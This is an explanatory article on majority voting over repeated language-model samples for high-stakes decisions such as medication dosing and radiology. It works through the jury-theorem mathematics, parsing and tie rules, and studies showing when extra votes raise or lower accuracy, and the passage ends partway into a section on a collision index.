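# Majority voting over sampled model outputs in high-stakes decisions: when it reduces error and when it fails

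## What does it mean to put a model's answers to a vote?

A large language model can give different answers to the same question. In majority voting, a program deals with this by asking the model the question several times and acting on the most common answer. Researchers introduced the method in 2022 to raise scores on reasoning problems such as school mathematics. They have since applied it to questions where a wrong answer can hurt someone, including those about drug doses and radiology.

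### One question, five samples

A Reddit user asked, "Can I take 1500mg of paracetamol at once?" The answer is no, because the limit for a single adult dose is 1,000 mg. *Can I Take Another Dose?* (Kousar, Han and colleagues, 2026) collected 230 questions of this kind about paracetamol and ibuprofen and asked each of eight language models every question five times. The prompt asked for a short explanation, a confidence score from 1 to 10 and a letter: A for yes, B for no, C for a question that lacks the information needed to decide. Each of the five replies is a *sample*, one answer drawn from a model that might answer differently next time. The most common letter among the five became the model's final answer.

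Suppose the five letters for the paracetamol question are B, A, B, C and B. "No" (B) wins 60% of the vote, two votes ahead of each runner-up, and the system advises against the dose. Three votes out of five is a majority, meaning more than half. A plurality only requires more votes than any other answer, and most systems called majority voting accept a plurality. If one of the three Bs had been an A, "yes" (A) and "no" would have tied. If two had been As, the system would have approved one and a half times the permitted dose. The system counts only the letters, not the explanations or confidence scores.

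### Why the answers differ

A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each step, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software samples one, meaning it picks at random according to those probabilities. Each token affects all the later ones, so a different pick early on can lead to different reasoning and a different answer.

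A setting called temperature, T, controls how random the pick is. The software divides the model's raw score z for each token by T before it turns the scores into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σⱼ exp(z(j)/T)

If two tokens have probabilities of 60% and 40% at temperature T = 1, they have probabilities of about 69% and 31% at T = 0.5. As T approaches 0, the probability of the more likely token approaches 100%. "Temperature 0" therefore means always choosing the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding. Kousar and colleagues ran their open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download) at a temperature of 0.7.

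Even at temperature 0, where repeated samples should in principle be identical and leave nothing to vote on, a model's answers can differ. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, the AI company Thinking Machines sent the open model Qwen3-235B the same request for information about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 distinct replies. All 1,000 matched for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The replies differed because computers round the results of additions, so a sum can depend on the order of its terms, and on a shared server that order changes with the number of requests the machine is handling together. When the engineers kept the order constant, all 1,000 replies were identical. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism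 in LLM Inference* reports that in models that write out long reasoning before they answer, such tiny rounding differences can lead to different chains of thought.

Many commercial models do not offer temperature 0. GPT-5.4 accepts a temperature setting only when reasoning is switched off, according to OpenAI's developer guide *Using GPT-5.4*. In *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models*, Suzuki (2026) sent identical requests to 14 commercial deployments, each a particular model reached through a particular provider, and eight of them rejected temperature 0. The task was to judge whether documents for blood glucose meters met a stated requirement. Suzuki ran each of 70 prompts five times on each of two days, and 12 of the 14 deployments changed their verdict on at least one prompt. For one prompt, five runs of claude-opus-5-5 on the same day returned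 three verdicts of "Cannot determine", one of "Satisfied" and one of "Not satisfied".

Still, within a day every deployment gave a stable verdict on at least 52 of the 70 prompts. Other tasks produce far more variation. In *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025), a system reviewed each patient's medication ten times, and only 27 of 190 patients (14.2%) received highly consistent outputs. A vote can change the outcome only when the samples disagree, because otherwise it returns the same answer that a single sample would have given.

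### Extracting and counting the answers

A single letter in a fixed format is easy to read off, but when the model writes out its reasoning, a program has to find the final answer in the text. The usual approach is to ask the model to end with a set phrase and then search for it. For multiple-choice questions, *Why Do Multilingual Reasoning Gaps Emerge in Reasoning Language Models?* (2025) uses the last match in the reply. If the search finds nothing, a second model extracts the answer.

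Pattern searches can fail on a large share of replies. Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026), in *BERT-as-a-Judge*, ran 36 open models on 15 tasks and asked each to close with "Final answer:". On mathematics problems with free-form answers, parsing failed on more than 60% of Llama-3 70B's replies and about 20% of Qwen-3 32B's. On multiple-choice questions, failure rates for mid-sized and large models were often near zero. A well-built parser can do much better. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) used one that failed on only 1.3% of 500 replies that the researchers checked by hand. Nearly half of those failures were replies with several contradictory answers. The rest were replies that buried the answer in thousands of tokens or repeated characters without end.

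That study left unparseable replies out of its accuracy figures, whereas *More Accurate or More Efficient?* (2026) counted them as wrong. In a vote, this choice can change the result. Suppose one of the five paracetamol samples is unreadable and the others are B, B, A and C. B ("no") leads with two votes, which is half of the readable answers but 40% of all samples. A plurality rule returns "no", and a rule that requires three votes out of five returns nothing. Keeping the unreadable sample in the denominator is more cautious, because it then lowers the winner's share instead of raising it.

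A voting system also needs a rule for ties. Kousar and colleagues counted a tie as an incorrect answer, which works for a benchmark but not for a live system, where somebody is waiting for a reply. A live system can draw more samples, pick at random, fall back on a safe default such as "no", or give no answer. An odd number of votes rules out ties only when there are two possible answers. If there are three, a vote of five can still split 2–2–1.

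The program must decide which free-text answers count as the same before it can count votes. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues give the example of "2.00" and "2$", two forms of one answer that a character-by-character comparison would treat as different. They trained a small model to judge whether an answer matches a known correct one. On the MATH benchmark it was right 93.7% of the time, against 73.3% for pattern matching. A vote has no known correct answer, so the program has to compare the samples with each other. One way is to have a model judge whether each pair of answers means the same, then group the matching answers and count each group. "Not yet, leave six hours between doses" and "No, it is too soon, wait the full six hours" belong in the same group. If the grouping is too loose, it merges "wait four hours" with "wait six hours", and the winning group then contains advice that may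 break the dosing rule. If it is too strict, a correct answer in four different wordings gets one vote per wording and loses to a wrong answer that appears twice.

Agreement on a label can also hide differences in the evidence given for it. In Suzuki's experiment, some deployments gave the same verdict in all five runs of a prompt but cited different passages as evidence. This happened on up to 30 of the 70 prompts.

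### Self-consistency in 2022

The method entered the field with Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. Researchers had recently found that models solve more problems when the prompt contains worked examples, which lead the model to write out its steps. They called this chain-of-thought prompting and used it with greedy decoding, so that each question got one chain of reasoning. The team at Google Research changed the procedure to the following:

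1. Prompt the model with worked examples, as before.
2. Sample many different chains of reasoning instead of taking the greedy one.
3. Set the reasoning aside and return the most frequent final answer.

The winner among m samples is the answer a that maximises Σᵢ 1(aᵢ = a), where the term is 1 if sample i gave the answer a and 0 otherwise. *Self-consistency* refers to this whole procedure, always with a single model. It was based on the hypothesis that correct reasoning can take different forms but reaches the same answer, while faulty reasoning tends to produce different wrong answers.

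Wang and colleagues tested four models with 40 samples per question and averaged the results over ten runs. The gains in the paper's summary all come from one of them, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 called code-davinci-002:

| Benchmark | Greedy, one answer (%) | Vote of 40 samples (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 60.1 | 78.0 | 17.9 |
| AQuA (algebra, multiple choice) | 39.8 | 52.0 | 12.2 |
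| SVAMP (word problems) | 75.8 | 86.8 | 11.0 |
| StrategyQA (yes/no, common sense) | 73.4 | 79.8 | 6.4 |
| ARC-challenge (school science) | 83.6 | 87.5 | 3.9 |

Weaker models gained less. Voting raised the 20-billion-parameter UL2's score on GSM8K from 4.1% to 7.3%. The team also tried weighting each vote by the probability the model assigned to the whole reply. With Google's PaLM-540B on GSM8K, the best weighted version scored 74.1% and the plain count 74.4%, because the model gave similar probabilities to nearly all its replies, right or wrong.

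The baseline in these comparisons is a greedy answer, which can be more accurate than a single random sample. On AQuA, UL2 scored 23.6% with greedy decoding, 19.7% with one sample and 24.9% with a vote of five. The vote therefore gained about five points over one sample, but only 1.3 points over greedy decoding.

Voting helps most when a model's wrong answers are scattered, as the 2022 models' were on many of these problems. If the model's most likely answer is wrong, voting helps much less because more samples only reinforce the error, as *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) points out. Wang and colleagues also limited the method to questions with a fixed set of possible answers, though they thought it could extend to open-ended text if someone found a good measure of whether two answers agree.

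### Ensembles and outside checks

The voters can also be different models, which is called an ensemble vote and is used because models with different training may make different mistakes. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (Wind, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested both forms of voting on 200 radiology questions: repeated samples from one model, usually 20 per question, and majority votes among three models. Both forms treat agreement as a sign of correctness, without checking the answer itself.

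An outside check, unlike a vote, examines each answer itself. A proof checker rejects a formal proof if any step doesn't follow, and a test suite runs a candidate program on inputs with known results. With a reliable check, one correct candidate is enough, even if a wrong answer is more common. Let q be the success probability, the chance that one sample is correct on this particular question. The chance that at least one of n independent samples is correct is then 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. For q = 0.1 and n = 20, that is an 88% chance of having a correct answer for the checker to find. The same 20 samples would contain two correct answers on average, and a vote would fail if any one wrong answer appeared more often than the correct one.

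Such checks cover only what someone has formalised. A program can pass every test and still fail on an input that nobody tested, and a proof checker cannot check whether the formal statement matches what its user meant to prove. In medicine there is often no usable check, even for explicit rules such as the dosing limits printed on a packet. Kousar and colleagues wrote a program to extract the drug, dose and timing from each question and apply those rules. It could process only 38 of the 230 questions, and it got 34.2% of those right. Everyday descriptions of who took what and when were too irregular for it. Partial checks are easier to build. Suzuki's system looks up every quotation in the source document, which catches an invented quotation but not a wrong conclusion drawn from a real one.

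### Average accuracy and harm

A vote treats all wrong answers alike, and so does accuracy, the usual measure of its success. In the dosing study, Qwen2.5-14B and GPT-4o-mini had nearly the same accuracy after the five-sample vote, answering 122 and 125 of the 230 questions correctly. But 114 of the questions described a dose that the rules prohibit, and Qwen2.5-14B approved 16 of those doses while GPT-4o-mini approved 55.

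Counting only the dangerous errors can also mislead, because a system can avoid them by refusing everything. A program that always answers "no" never approves a prohibited dose, and it scores 49.6% on this benchmark, higher than one of the eight models and the same as another. It also answers "no" to all 74 people who asked about a permitted dose.

Wind and colleagues applied the distinction to their radiology questions. A radiologist marked which wrong options could plausibly lead to meaningful harm, delay or major mismanagement if a clinician acted on them, and the researchers call choosing one of these a high-risk error. A system can become more accurate and still make more of these errors. When the researchers replaced a simple lookup of reference articles with a multi-step search, average accuracy over 34 models rose from 76.0% to 78.1%, but high-risk errors also rose, from 9.6% to 10.3%.

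An answer also needs more support when being wrong about it would do more harm. Suppose that approving a prohibited dose is ten times as bad as refusing a permitted one, and let p be the probability that the dose is permitted. Approving then has an expected harm of 10(1 − p) and refusing has an expected harm of p, so approval makes sense only when p is above 10/11, or about 91%. A plurality rule would approve on three votes against two. Requiring more votes to approve than to refuse moves the rule in the right direction, but the share of votes for approval is not the same as p.

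A system does not have to answer every case. It can *abstain*, or decline to answer, for instance whenever its samples disagree. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026), a study of models on multi-step tasks, answering only when three runs agreed raised accuracy by 6 to 14 points for three of four models, compared with 0 to 2 points for a vote, but left roughly four in ten questions unanswered. A system can also *defer*, or pass the case to a named alternative, such as a pharmacist or a stronger model, to make the decision.

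## When does a majority vote reduce error?

On a yes/no question, a majority vote lowers the chance of a wrong answer if each sample is more likely to be right than wrong, and raises it if each sample is more likely to be wrong. Most systems face questions of both kinds, so the overall effect depends on how the success probability q varies across questions. It can't be determined from the average accuracy of a single sample.

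### Condorcet's jury theorem

The basic result comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher who in 1785 studied how reliably a jury reaches the correct verdict by majority. Karge (2026), in *Bridging Dependence*, lists the assumptions behind it:

1. There are exactly two options, one of which is correct.
2. Each voter picks exactly one of them.
3. Every voter has the same probability q of picking the correct one.
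4. That probability is above one half.
5. The voters are independent, so one voter's mistake does not make another's more likely.

If all five hold, the probability that a majority of an odd number of voters is right increases with the number of voters and approaches 1.

The exact probability comes from counting. Let K be the number of votes, an odd number, and let m = (K + 1)/2 be the number needed for a majority. The chance that exactly j votes are correct is C(K, j) qʲ (1 − q)ᴷ⁻ʲ, where C(K, j) is the number of ways to choose j votes out of K. The majority is right whenever j is at least m, so its success probability is

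P_K(q) = Σ C(K, j) qʲ (1 − q)ᴷ⁻ʲ, summed over j from m to K.

If three votes are independent and each is correct with probability q, the majority is correct with probability q³ + 3q²(1 − q). At q = 0.9, all three votes are correct 72.9% of the time and exactly two are correct 24.3% of the time, so the majority is correct 97.2% of the time. The table gives the chance of a correct majority, in percent, for other values.

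| q | 1 vote | 3 votes | 5 votes | 11 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 90.0 | 97.2 | 99.1 | 99.97 |
| 0.8 | 80.0 | 89.6 | 94.2 | 98.8 |
| 0.6 | 60.0 | 64.8 | 68.3 | 75.3 |
| 0.5 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| 0.4 | 40.0 | 35.2 | 31.7 | 24.7 |
| 0.1 | 10.0 | 2.8 | 0.9 | 0.03 |

Voting increases error when q is below 0.5. At q = 0.4, the wrong answer has a 60% chance on each sample, and voting raises that chance by as much as it would raise the correct answer's chance at q = 0.6.

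Two extra votes can change the result only if the existing votes are one apart. If the correct answer trails by one, both new votes must be correct to rescue it. If it leads by one, both must be wrong to overturn it. Subtracting the second probability from the first gives the gain from two more votes:

P_{K+2}(q) − P_K(q) = C(K, m) · (q(1 − q))ᵐ · (2q − 1)

Only the last factor can be negative, and it is negative whenever q is below one half. As votes are added, the middle factor shrinks quickly when q is near 0 or 1 and slowly when q is near one half, so extra votes keep making a difference on close questions long after they stop doing so on clear ones.

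Adding one vote to an odd number of votes does not improve accuracy if the system breaks ties at random. For example, four votes are exactly as accurate as three. Discarding one of the four at random never changes the winner of a 4–0 or 3–1 vote, and it turns a 2–2 tie into a 2–1 majority that is equally likely to favor either answer, just as a random tie-break would.

For human voters, independence is the doubtful assumption. Jurors hear the same witnesses, so a convincing liar can mislead all of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) describes the usual fix, which is to assume independence only among voters who have been given the same evidence. But when that evidence is misleading, most voters are wrong, so the assumption that q exceeds one half fails instead.

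The same reasoning applies to repeated samples from one model, with the question taking the place of the evidence. Each sample uses fresh randomness and has the same q on that question, so independence holds almost by construction. It would fail if a provider returned a stored answer or if a call's input included earlier answers. But q may not be above one half on every question, and when different models vote, each may have a different q.

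### Averaging over questions

Suppose a model checks 1,000 prescriptions and answers yes or no to whether each is safe to dispense. Let q be the probability that a single sampled answer is correct, and P_K(q) the probability that the majority of K sampled answers is correct. On 850 of the prescriptions, q is 0.9. The other 150 contain something that misleads the model, and on those q is 0.1. The majority vote's expected accuracy is the average of P_K(q) over all the prescriptions, which is 0.85 · P_K(0.9) + 0.15 · P_K(0.1).

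| Votes | Correct among the 850 | Correct among the 150 | Accuracy | Accuracy if every q were 0.78 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 765 | 15 | 78.0% | 78.0% |
| 3 | 826 | 4 | 83.0% | 87.6% |
| 5 | 843 | 1 | 84.4% | 92.6% |
| 11 | 850 | 0 | 84.98% | 98.1% |
| Unlimited | 850 | 0 | 85% | 100% |

The last column applies Condorcet's formula directly to a measured single-sample accuracy of 78%. The forecast for eleven votes is 98.1% accuracy, but the system never exceeds 85%. It would make about 150 mistakes per 1,000 prescriptions, compared with a forecast of 19.

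As the number of votes grows, accuracy on yes/no questions approaches the share of questions where q, the probability that a single sample is correct, is above one half, plus half the share where q is exactly one half. More votes don't change q, but changing the model, the prompt or the information the model receives can.

Voting also makes errors more likely on the 150 misleading prescriptions. On average, a single sample gets 135 of them wrong, a majority vote of three gets 146 wrong, and a majority vote of five gets 149 wrong. Overall accuracy still rises by five percentage points with the first two extra samples, by 1.4 points with the next two, and by 0.6 points with all further samples combined.

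The prescriptions meet the conditions of a more modest jury theorem by Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012). Instead of assuming that q is always above one half, the theorem assumes that values of q any given distance above one half are at least as common as values the same distance below. Here, 850 prescriptions have q 0.4 above one half and 150 have q 0.4 below it. Under this condition, accuracy never falls as pairs of votes are added, but it approaches a limit below 100%.

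### How more votes can lower accuracy

Suppose a model decides whether each scan in a large set needs urgent review. q is 0.8 on 70% of the scans and 0.4 on the other 30%. The weaker condition fails because 30% of the scans have a q 0.1 below one half and none has a q 0.1 above it.

| Votes | q = 0.8 (70% of scans) | q = 0.4 (30% of scans) | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 40.0% | 68.0% |
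| 3 | 89.6% | 35.2% | 73.3% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 31.7% | 75.5% |
| 9 | 98.0% | 26.7% | 76.6% |
| 11 | 98.8% | 24.7% | 76.6% |
| 51 | almost 100% | 7.4% | 72.2% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 0% | 70.0% |

Accuracy rises from 68% with one vote to a peak of 76.63% with nine, slips to 76.58% with eleven and then falls towards 70%. By nine votes, the majority is already right on nearly all the scans where each vote has a 0.8 chance of being correct. Where that chance is 0.4, the majority's accuracy is still falling, because errors accumulate slowly when the chance is close to 0.5. Going from nine votes to eleven therefore lowers overall accuracy slightly, since the 0.60 points lost on the harder scans outweigh the 0.55 gained on the easier ones.

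A team that tested only up to nine votes would see accuracy rise steadily and might expect it to keep rising. If the team then moved to 51 votes to be safe, it would pay more than five times as much for a system about four points less accurate.

Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *Are More LM Calls All You Need?*, found that the accuracy of majority votes over answers from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 first rose and then fell on 151 high-school physics questions as the number of votes grew. The same happened on 500 claims that the model had to mark as supported, refuted, disputed or lacking evidence, in tests that ran from 2 to 1,000 votes. The researchers asked the model each question 400 times at a temperature of 0.1, simulated votes of different sizes by drawing from the stored answers, and averaged the results over 1,000 runs.

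Chen and colleagues then classed a question as easy if unlimited votes would produce the right answer and difficult if they would produce a wrong one. In the physics set, 53% of the questions were easy and 47% were difficult. Adding votes steadily raised accuracy on the easy questions and lowered it on the difficult ones. With unlimited votes, GPT-3.5 would therefore answer 53% of the questions correctly.

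For two groups of questions, the turning point follows from the formula for two extra votes. Let a fraction α of the questions have q = p₁, above one half, and let the rest have q = p₂, below it. Two more votes raise accuracy as long as

α(2p₁ − 1)(p₁(1 − p₁))ᵐ > (1 − α)(1 − 2p₂)(p₂(1 − p₂))ᵐ

For the scans, this condition becomes 0.42 × 0.16ᵐ > 0.06 × 0.24ᵐ, or 7 > 1.5ᵐ. It holds up to m = 4, the step from seven votes to nine, and fails at m = 5, the step from nine to eleven. In general, majority-vote accuracy rises and then falls if single-sample accuracy is closer to one half on the difficult questions than on the easy ones (p₁ + p₂ > 1) and going from one vote to three raises accuracy. If single-sample accuracy is closer to one half on the easy questions, majority-vote accuracy can dip first and recover later. For the prescriptions, the single-sample accuracies of 0.9 and 0.1 are equally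 far from one half, so majority-vote accuracy never changes direction as votes are added.

Chen and colleagues' theorem pairs these conditions with the wrong shapes. Their proof treats p₁(1 − p₁) as the larger of the two products when p₁ + p₂ > 1, but it is the smaller. However, their table of the best number of votes agrees with the inequality above.

GPT-3.5 is far weaker than current models, and a stronger model would have a low q on fewer of these test questions. But the arithmetic still applies to any model that is wrong slightly more often than right on part of its work. *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?* (Liu, 2026) cites a slight decline that Khan and colleagues reported in 2024 for GPT-4-Turbo, a stronger model, when it judged between two answers.

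Liu also built five sets of questions on which a single sample is right exactly 75% of the time. The table shows how voting affects accuracy on each set, in percent.

| Set of questions | 1 vote | 3 votes | 5 votes | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% at q = 1, 25% at q = 0 | 75.0 | 75.0 | 75.0 | 75.0 |
| 67% at q = 1, 33% at q = 0.25 | 75.0 | 71.9 | 70.1 | 66.7 |
| 58% at q = 1, 21% at q = 0.6, 21% at q = 0.2 | 75.0 | 74.0 | 73.8 | 79.2 |
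| 70% at q = 0.9, 30% at q = 0.4 | 75.0 | 78.6 | 78.9 | 70.0 |
| 49% at q = 1, 51% at q = 0.51 | 75.0 | 75.3 | 75.4 | 100.0 |

Neither the starting accuracy nor the accuracy after a few votes reliably predicts the limit. The set with the highest accuracy at five votes has a limit of 70%. The set with a limit of 100% gains less than half a percentage point in the first five votes and is still below 79% after 101, because a q of 0.51 is so close to a coin flip.

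### More than two options

With more than two options, a vote can find the correct answer even when most samples are wrong, as long as the correct answer is the model's most likely one. Suppose a model must choose between "yes", "no" and "not enough information", and the correct answer is "no". If the model answers "no" 45% of the time, "yes" 30% and "not enough information" 25%, each sample is more likely to be wrong than right, but with enough samples "no" is almost certain to get the most votes.

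Chen and colleagues proved this by comparing the correct answer with one wrong answer at a time. Each sample adds one to the correct answer's lead, subtracts one, or leaves it unchanged. If the correct answer is more likely than the wrong one, the average change is positive, so by the law of large numbers the lead over many votes is almost certainly positive too. The same holds for every wrong answer, and there are finitely many of them, so the correct answer almost certainly wins a large enough vote. By the same argument, a wrong answer almost certainly wins if it is the most likely one. On one of the claims in their test, GPT-3.5 gave the correct answer 34% of the time and a particular wrong answer 56% of the time, so a large enough vote would almost certainly return the wrong one.

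How a model spreads its errors therefore matters. Liu compares two three-option questions with the same q. On one, all the errors fall on a single wrong option, and on the other they split evenly between two. At q = 0.4, a vote of three is right 35.2% of the time when the errors are concentrated and 42.4% when they are split. The difference comes from three-way ties, which can occur only when the errors are split. A random tie-break resolves these ties correctly one time in three. As the number of votes grows, accuracy approaches 0% with concentrated errors and 100% with split ones.

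On a question with four options, let q be the chance that a single sampled answer is correct. If the model's errors are spread evenly over the three wrong options, a majority vote with enough samples will pick the correct answer for any q above 25%. If the errors all fall on one option, q must exceed 50%, as on a yes/no question. Accuracy with unlimited votes is therefore the share of questions on which the correct answer is the model's most likely one, apart from exact ties. Estimating this share requires recording which wrong answers the model gave as well as how often it was wrong.

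The lead also determines how many votes are needed for a reliable result. Karge restates a theorem that with M options and K independent votes, the correct answer wins with a probability of at least 1 − (M − 1) · exp(−KΔ²/2) if its probability exceeds that of every rival by at least Δ. For five options, a lead of 0.3 and 100 votes, this minimum is about 96%, and the true figure is usually higher.

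When wrong answers are split among several alternatives, the correct answer can get the most votes without getting more than half, so a rule that requires more than half misses some correct answers. In *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference*, Liu (2026) ran the open model Qwen3-14B nine times on each of 496 school mathematics problems. A single sample was correct 91.89% of the time, a strict majority of the nine votes was correct on 92.74% of the problems, and a plurality vote with ties broken at random was correct on 93.25%.

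### A test with two samples per question

Nobody knows q for each question in advance, and estimating it well takes many samples. But the same paper by Liu shows that two samples per question are sometimes enough to establish that three votes will be more accurate than one. The test applies to yes/no decisions and needs questions with known answers. If single-sample accuracy exceeds one half, and exactly one of the two samples is right more than twice as often as both are wrong, three votes are certain to be more accurate than one.

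The proof uses the averages of q, q² and q³ over the questions, written s₁, s₂ and s₃.

1. Both samples are right on a share s₂ of the questions, and exactly one is right on a share 2(s₁ − s₂). The pairs therefore reveal s₁ and s₂.
2. Three-vote accuracy is the average of 3q² − 2q³, which is 3s₂ − 2s₃. Only s₃ is unknown, and the worst case is the largest s₃ that fits the pairs.
3. For any number t, the product (1 − q)(q − t)² is never negative, because q is at most 1. Its average cannot be negative either, which puts an upper limit on s₃. The tightest limit comes from t = (s₁ − s₂)/(1 − s₁), and it is s₃ ≤ s₂ − (s₁ − s₂)²/(1 − s₁).
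4. With this value of s₃, the gain from three votes over one is at least (s₁ − s₂) · [2(s₁ − s₂)/(1 − s₁) − 1]. This is positive when 2(s₁ − s₂) is greater than 1 − s₁.

The last condition means that two samples disagree more often than a single sample is wrong. A single sample's error rate equals the share of pairs in which both are wrong plus half the share in which exactly one is right. Subtracting that half from both sides shows that pairs with exactly one right must be more than twice as common as pairs with both wrong.

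On the 1,000 prescriptions, both samples are right 69% of the time, exactly one is right 18% of the time and both are wrong 13% of the time. Since 18% is less than twice 13%, the prescriptions fail the test, yet three votes raise accuracy from 78% to 83%. Failing the test means only that a loss can't be ruled out from pairs of samples. The same three percentages would arise if the model were always right on 63% of the prescriptions and had a q of 0.41 on the other 37%, but three votes would then lower accuracy to 76.4%. For these percentages, Liu's worst-case and best-case formulas give three-vote accuracies of 76.4% and 84.9%.

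The scans pass the test. Exactly one of two samples is right on 36.8% of them and both are wrong on 13.6%, so a majority of three votes must be right on at least 70.8%, compared with 68% for a single sample. The actual figure is 73.3%. This guarantee covers only three votes. Liu also derived limits on accuracy with unlimited votes, and for these percentages they are 49% and 100%. A system could therefore pass the test and improve with three votes, but be right less than half the time with a thousand.

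The pairs also show when voting is hardly worth trying, because a majority vote over three samples can change accuracy by at most half the rate at which two samples disagree. Liu tested three small open models on two yes/no tasks, judging whether two questions mean the same and whether a sentence answers a question. Each of the 18 combinations of model, task and temperature had 8,192 examples and five samples per example. On the second task, two samples from Qwen2.5-7B at a temperature of 0.2 disagreed on only 0.6% of the examples. Even after allowing for sampling error, a three-sample vote could add no more than about half a percentage point, and the observed gain was 0.01 points.

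By their estimated percentages, none of the 18 combinations passes the test for a guaranteed gain. Three votes still raised accuracy by more than a point in five of them, so the prescriptions are not an artificial exception. Liu then chose two further setups with more randomness, fixed them in advance and tried them on 6,144 new draws each. Both passed:

| Setup | Both wrong | Exactly one right | Guaranteed gain (points) | Observed gain (points) |
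|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B, temperature 2, longer question pairs | 966 | 2,310 | 0.70 | 3.22 |
| Phi-4-mini, temperature 2, wording varied at random | 709 | 1,770 | 0.72 | 4.65 |

The guaranteed gains allow for sampling error at 95% confidence. The observed gains come from a third sample on 1,024 of the draws in each setup.

These gains are relative to a single sample from the same setup, so they can be large because that setup's single samples are poor. When Liu raised Llama's temperature from 0.2 to 2 on the question-pair task, the gain from five votes grew from zero to 2.6 points. But single-sample accuracy fell from 65.3% to 60.2%, and the vote recovered only half of that loss. Phi-4-mini with varied wording reached 81.2% accuracy after three votes, while one sample with a plain, fixed question reached 84.3% on the same examples.

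## Why does one model repeat the same mistake across samples?

Repeated samples from one model share the same parameters, prompt and any documents in the prompt, and differ only in the random choice of tokens. A vote can remove a mistake caused by an unlucky choice of tokens, but a mistake caused by something the samples share will turn up in most of them. This is a *systematic error*, a wrong answer that the model tends to give to a particular question.

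### Votes on hard science questions

GPQA Diamond is a test of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics, with wrong options designed to look plausible. For *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Utkarsh Bahuguna sampled 64 answers to each question from each of two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, at a temperature of 0.7. Voting over all 64 answers raised Qwen's average accuracy from 34.2% to 36.9% and Llama's from 27.3% to 31.3%. But it lowered expected accuracy on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama.

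As with the prescriptions, voting can lower accuracy on most questions and still raise the average, if the gains on the rest are large enough. Suppose q is 0.2 on six questions out of ten, with one wrong answer more common than the right one, and 0.6 on the other four. A very large vote lowers accuracy on the six but raises average accuracy from 36% to 40%. In Bahuguna's data, the largest loss on a single question was 47 points and the largest gain was 70.

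The share of harmed questions overstates the damage because it counts every loss equally, however small. A vote of 64 from a pool of exactly 64 samples can come out only one way, so its accuracy on a question is either zero or 100%. (For 47 of Qwen's questions, the pool was slightly larger.) A question therefore counts as harmed whenever the vote is wrong and at least one of the 64 samples was right. If only one sample was right, voting lowered accuracy by 1.6 points, but the question counts the same as one that lost 47 points. Since the vote was wrong on 63% of the questions with Qwen and 69% with Llama, the harmed shares mostly reflect how hard the test is for these models. Llama's single samples scored barely above the 25% expected from random guessing.

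The average gain is also less reliable than it looks. Bahuguna formed hypotheses on 47 of the questions and tested them on the other 151. On those 151, Qwen scored 31.82% with one sample and 31.79% with 64, so its whole gain came from the first 47, which were easier.

### Trying to skip the harmful votes

If a signal that took little compute could identify which questions to vote on, a system could keep the gains from voting and avoid the losses. With the best number of votes for each question, Qwen would have scored 14 points more than with a single sample. Bahuguna thinks 10 to 12 points is more realistic, because the same samples were used to choose the number of votes and to calculate the score. Neither of two filters, or gates, for choosing those questions came close to that improvement.

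The agreement gate drew eight samples and returned their most common answer if at least 75% of them agreed. Otherwise, it used a vote of 64 samples. It scored 36.8% with Qwen and 31.2% with Llama, each within 0.2 points of always using the 64-sample vote, and used about a third fewer samples. Strong agreement was a poor sign of a correct answer. On questions where at least 75% of all samples agreed, the most common answer was right 52.5% of the time for Qwen and 28.6% for Llama, which was slightly less often than when Llama's samples were most divided.

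Bahuguna does not explain this failure, but the gate's design accounts for part of it. When six of eight samples agree, a vote of 64 will nearly always pick the same answer, so the gate returns the large vote's answer whichever branch it takes. The gate could save samples but had little chance of avoiding a wrong vote.

The other gate relied on entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens and is low when one token dominates. If the average entropy of four samples was low, the gate returned their most common answer, and otherwise it used 64 votes. On the 151 test questions it left Qwen's accuracy at 31.8%. This time Bahuguna found the cause, which was that the gate was measuring how predictable the prose was. Qwen's replies averaged 602 tokens, only one of which was the answer, and the mean entropy was 0.2232 nats (the unit for natural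 logarithms) with the answer token and 0.2237 without it.

Bahuguna then drew new samples from Qwen and examined only the answer token. Even in the typical sample that disagreed with the majority, the odds in favour of the chosen letter were at least 780 million to one. The chosen letter's lead over the next was no larger in correct samples than in wrong samples on the same question. Bahuguna infers that the reasoning has already fixed the answer by the time the model writes the letter, and that voting depends on variation in the reasoning between samples.

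A different experiment that Bahuguna cites fits this account. Iwase and colleagues (2026) cut off chains of reasoning partway and had the model finish them again. In all 20 combinations of model and benchmark, correct chains led back to their original answer more often than wrong ones did.

### Reasoning makes the remaining errors more alike

Many current models write out long reasoning before they answer, which makes them more accurate. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, found that this reasoning also makes their remaining mistakes more alike. Comparing reasoning models with older ones usually can't isolate this effect, because the models also differ in size and training. Testing Qwen3, a family of open models, avoids this problem because users can switch its reasoning on or off without changing its parameters. Althoubi ran the 8-billion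 and 32-billion-parameter versions both ways on 1,171 questions from five benchmarks, with eight samples per question at a temperature of 0.6.

The measure is the *collision index*, the chance that two wrong samples for the same question give the same wrong answer. If n samples are wrong and nₐ of them give the wrong answer a, then

C = Σₐ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / (n(n − 1))

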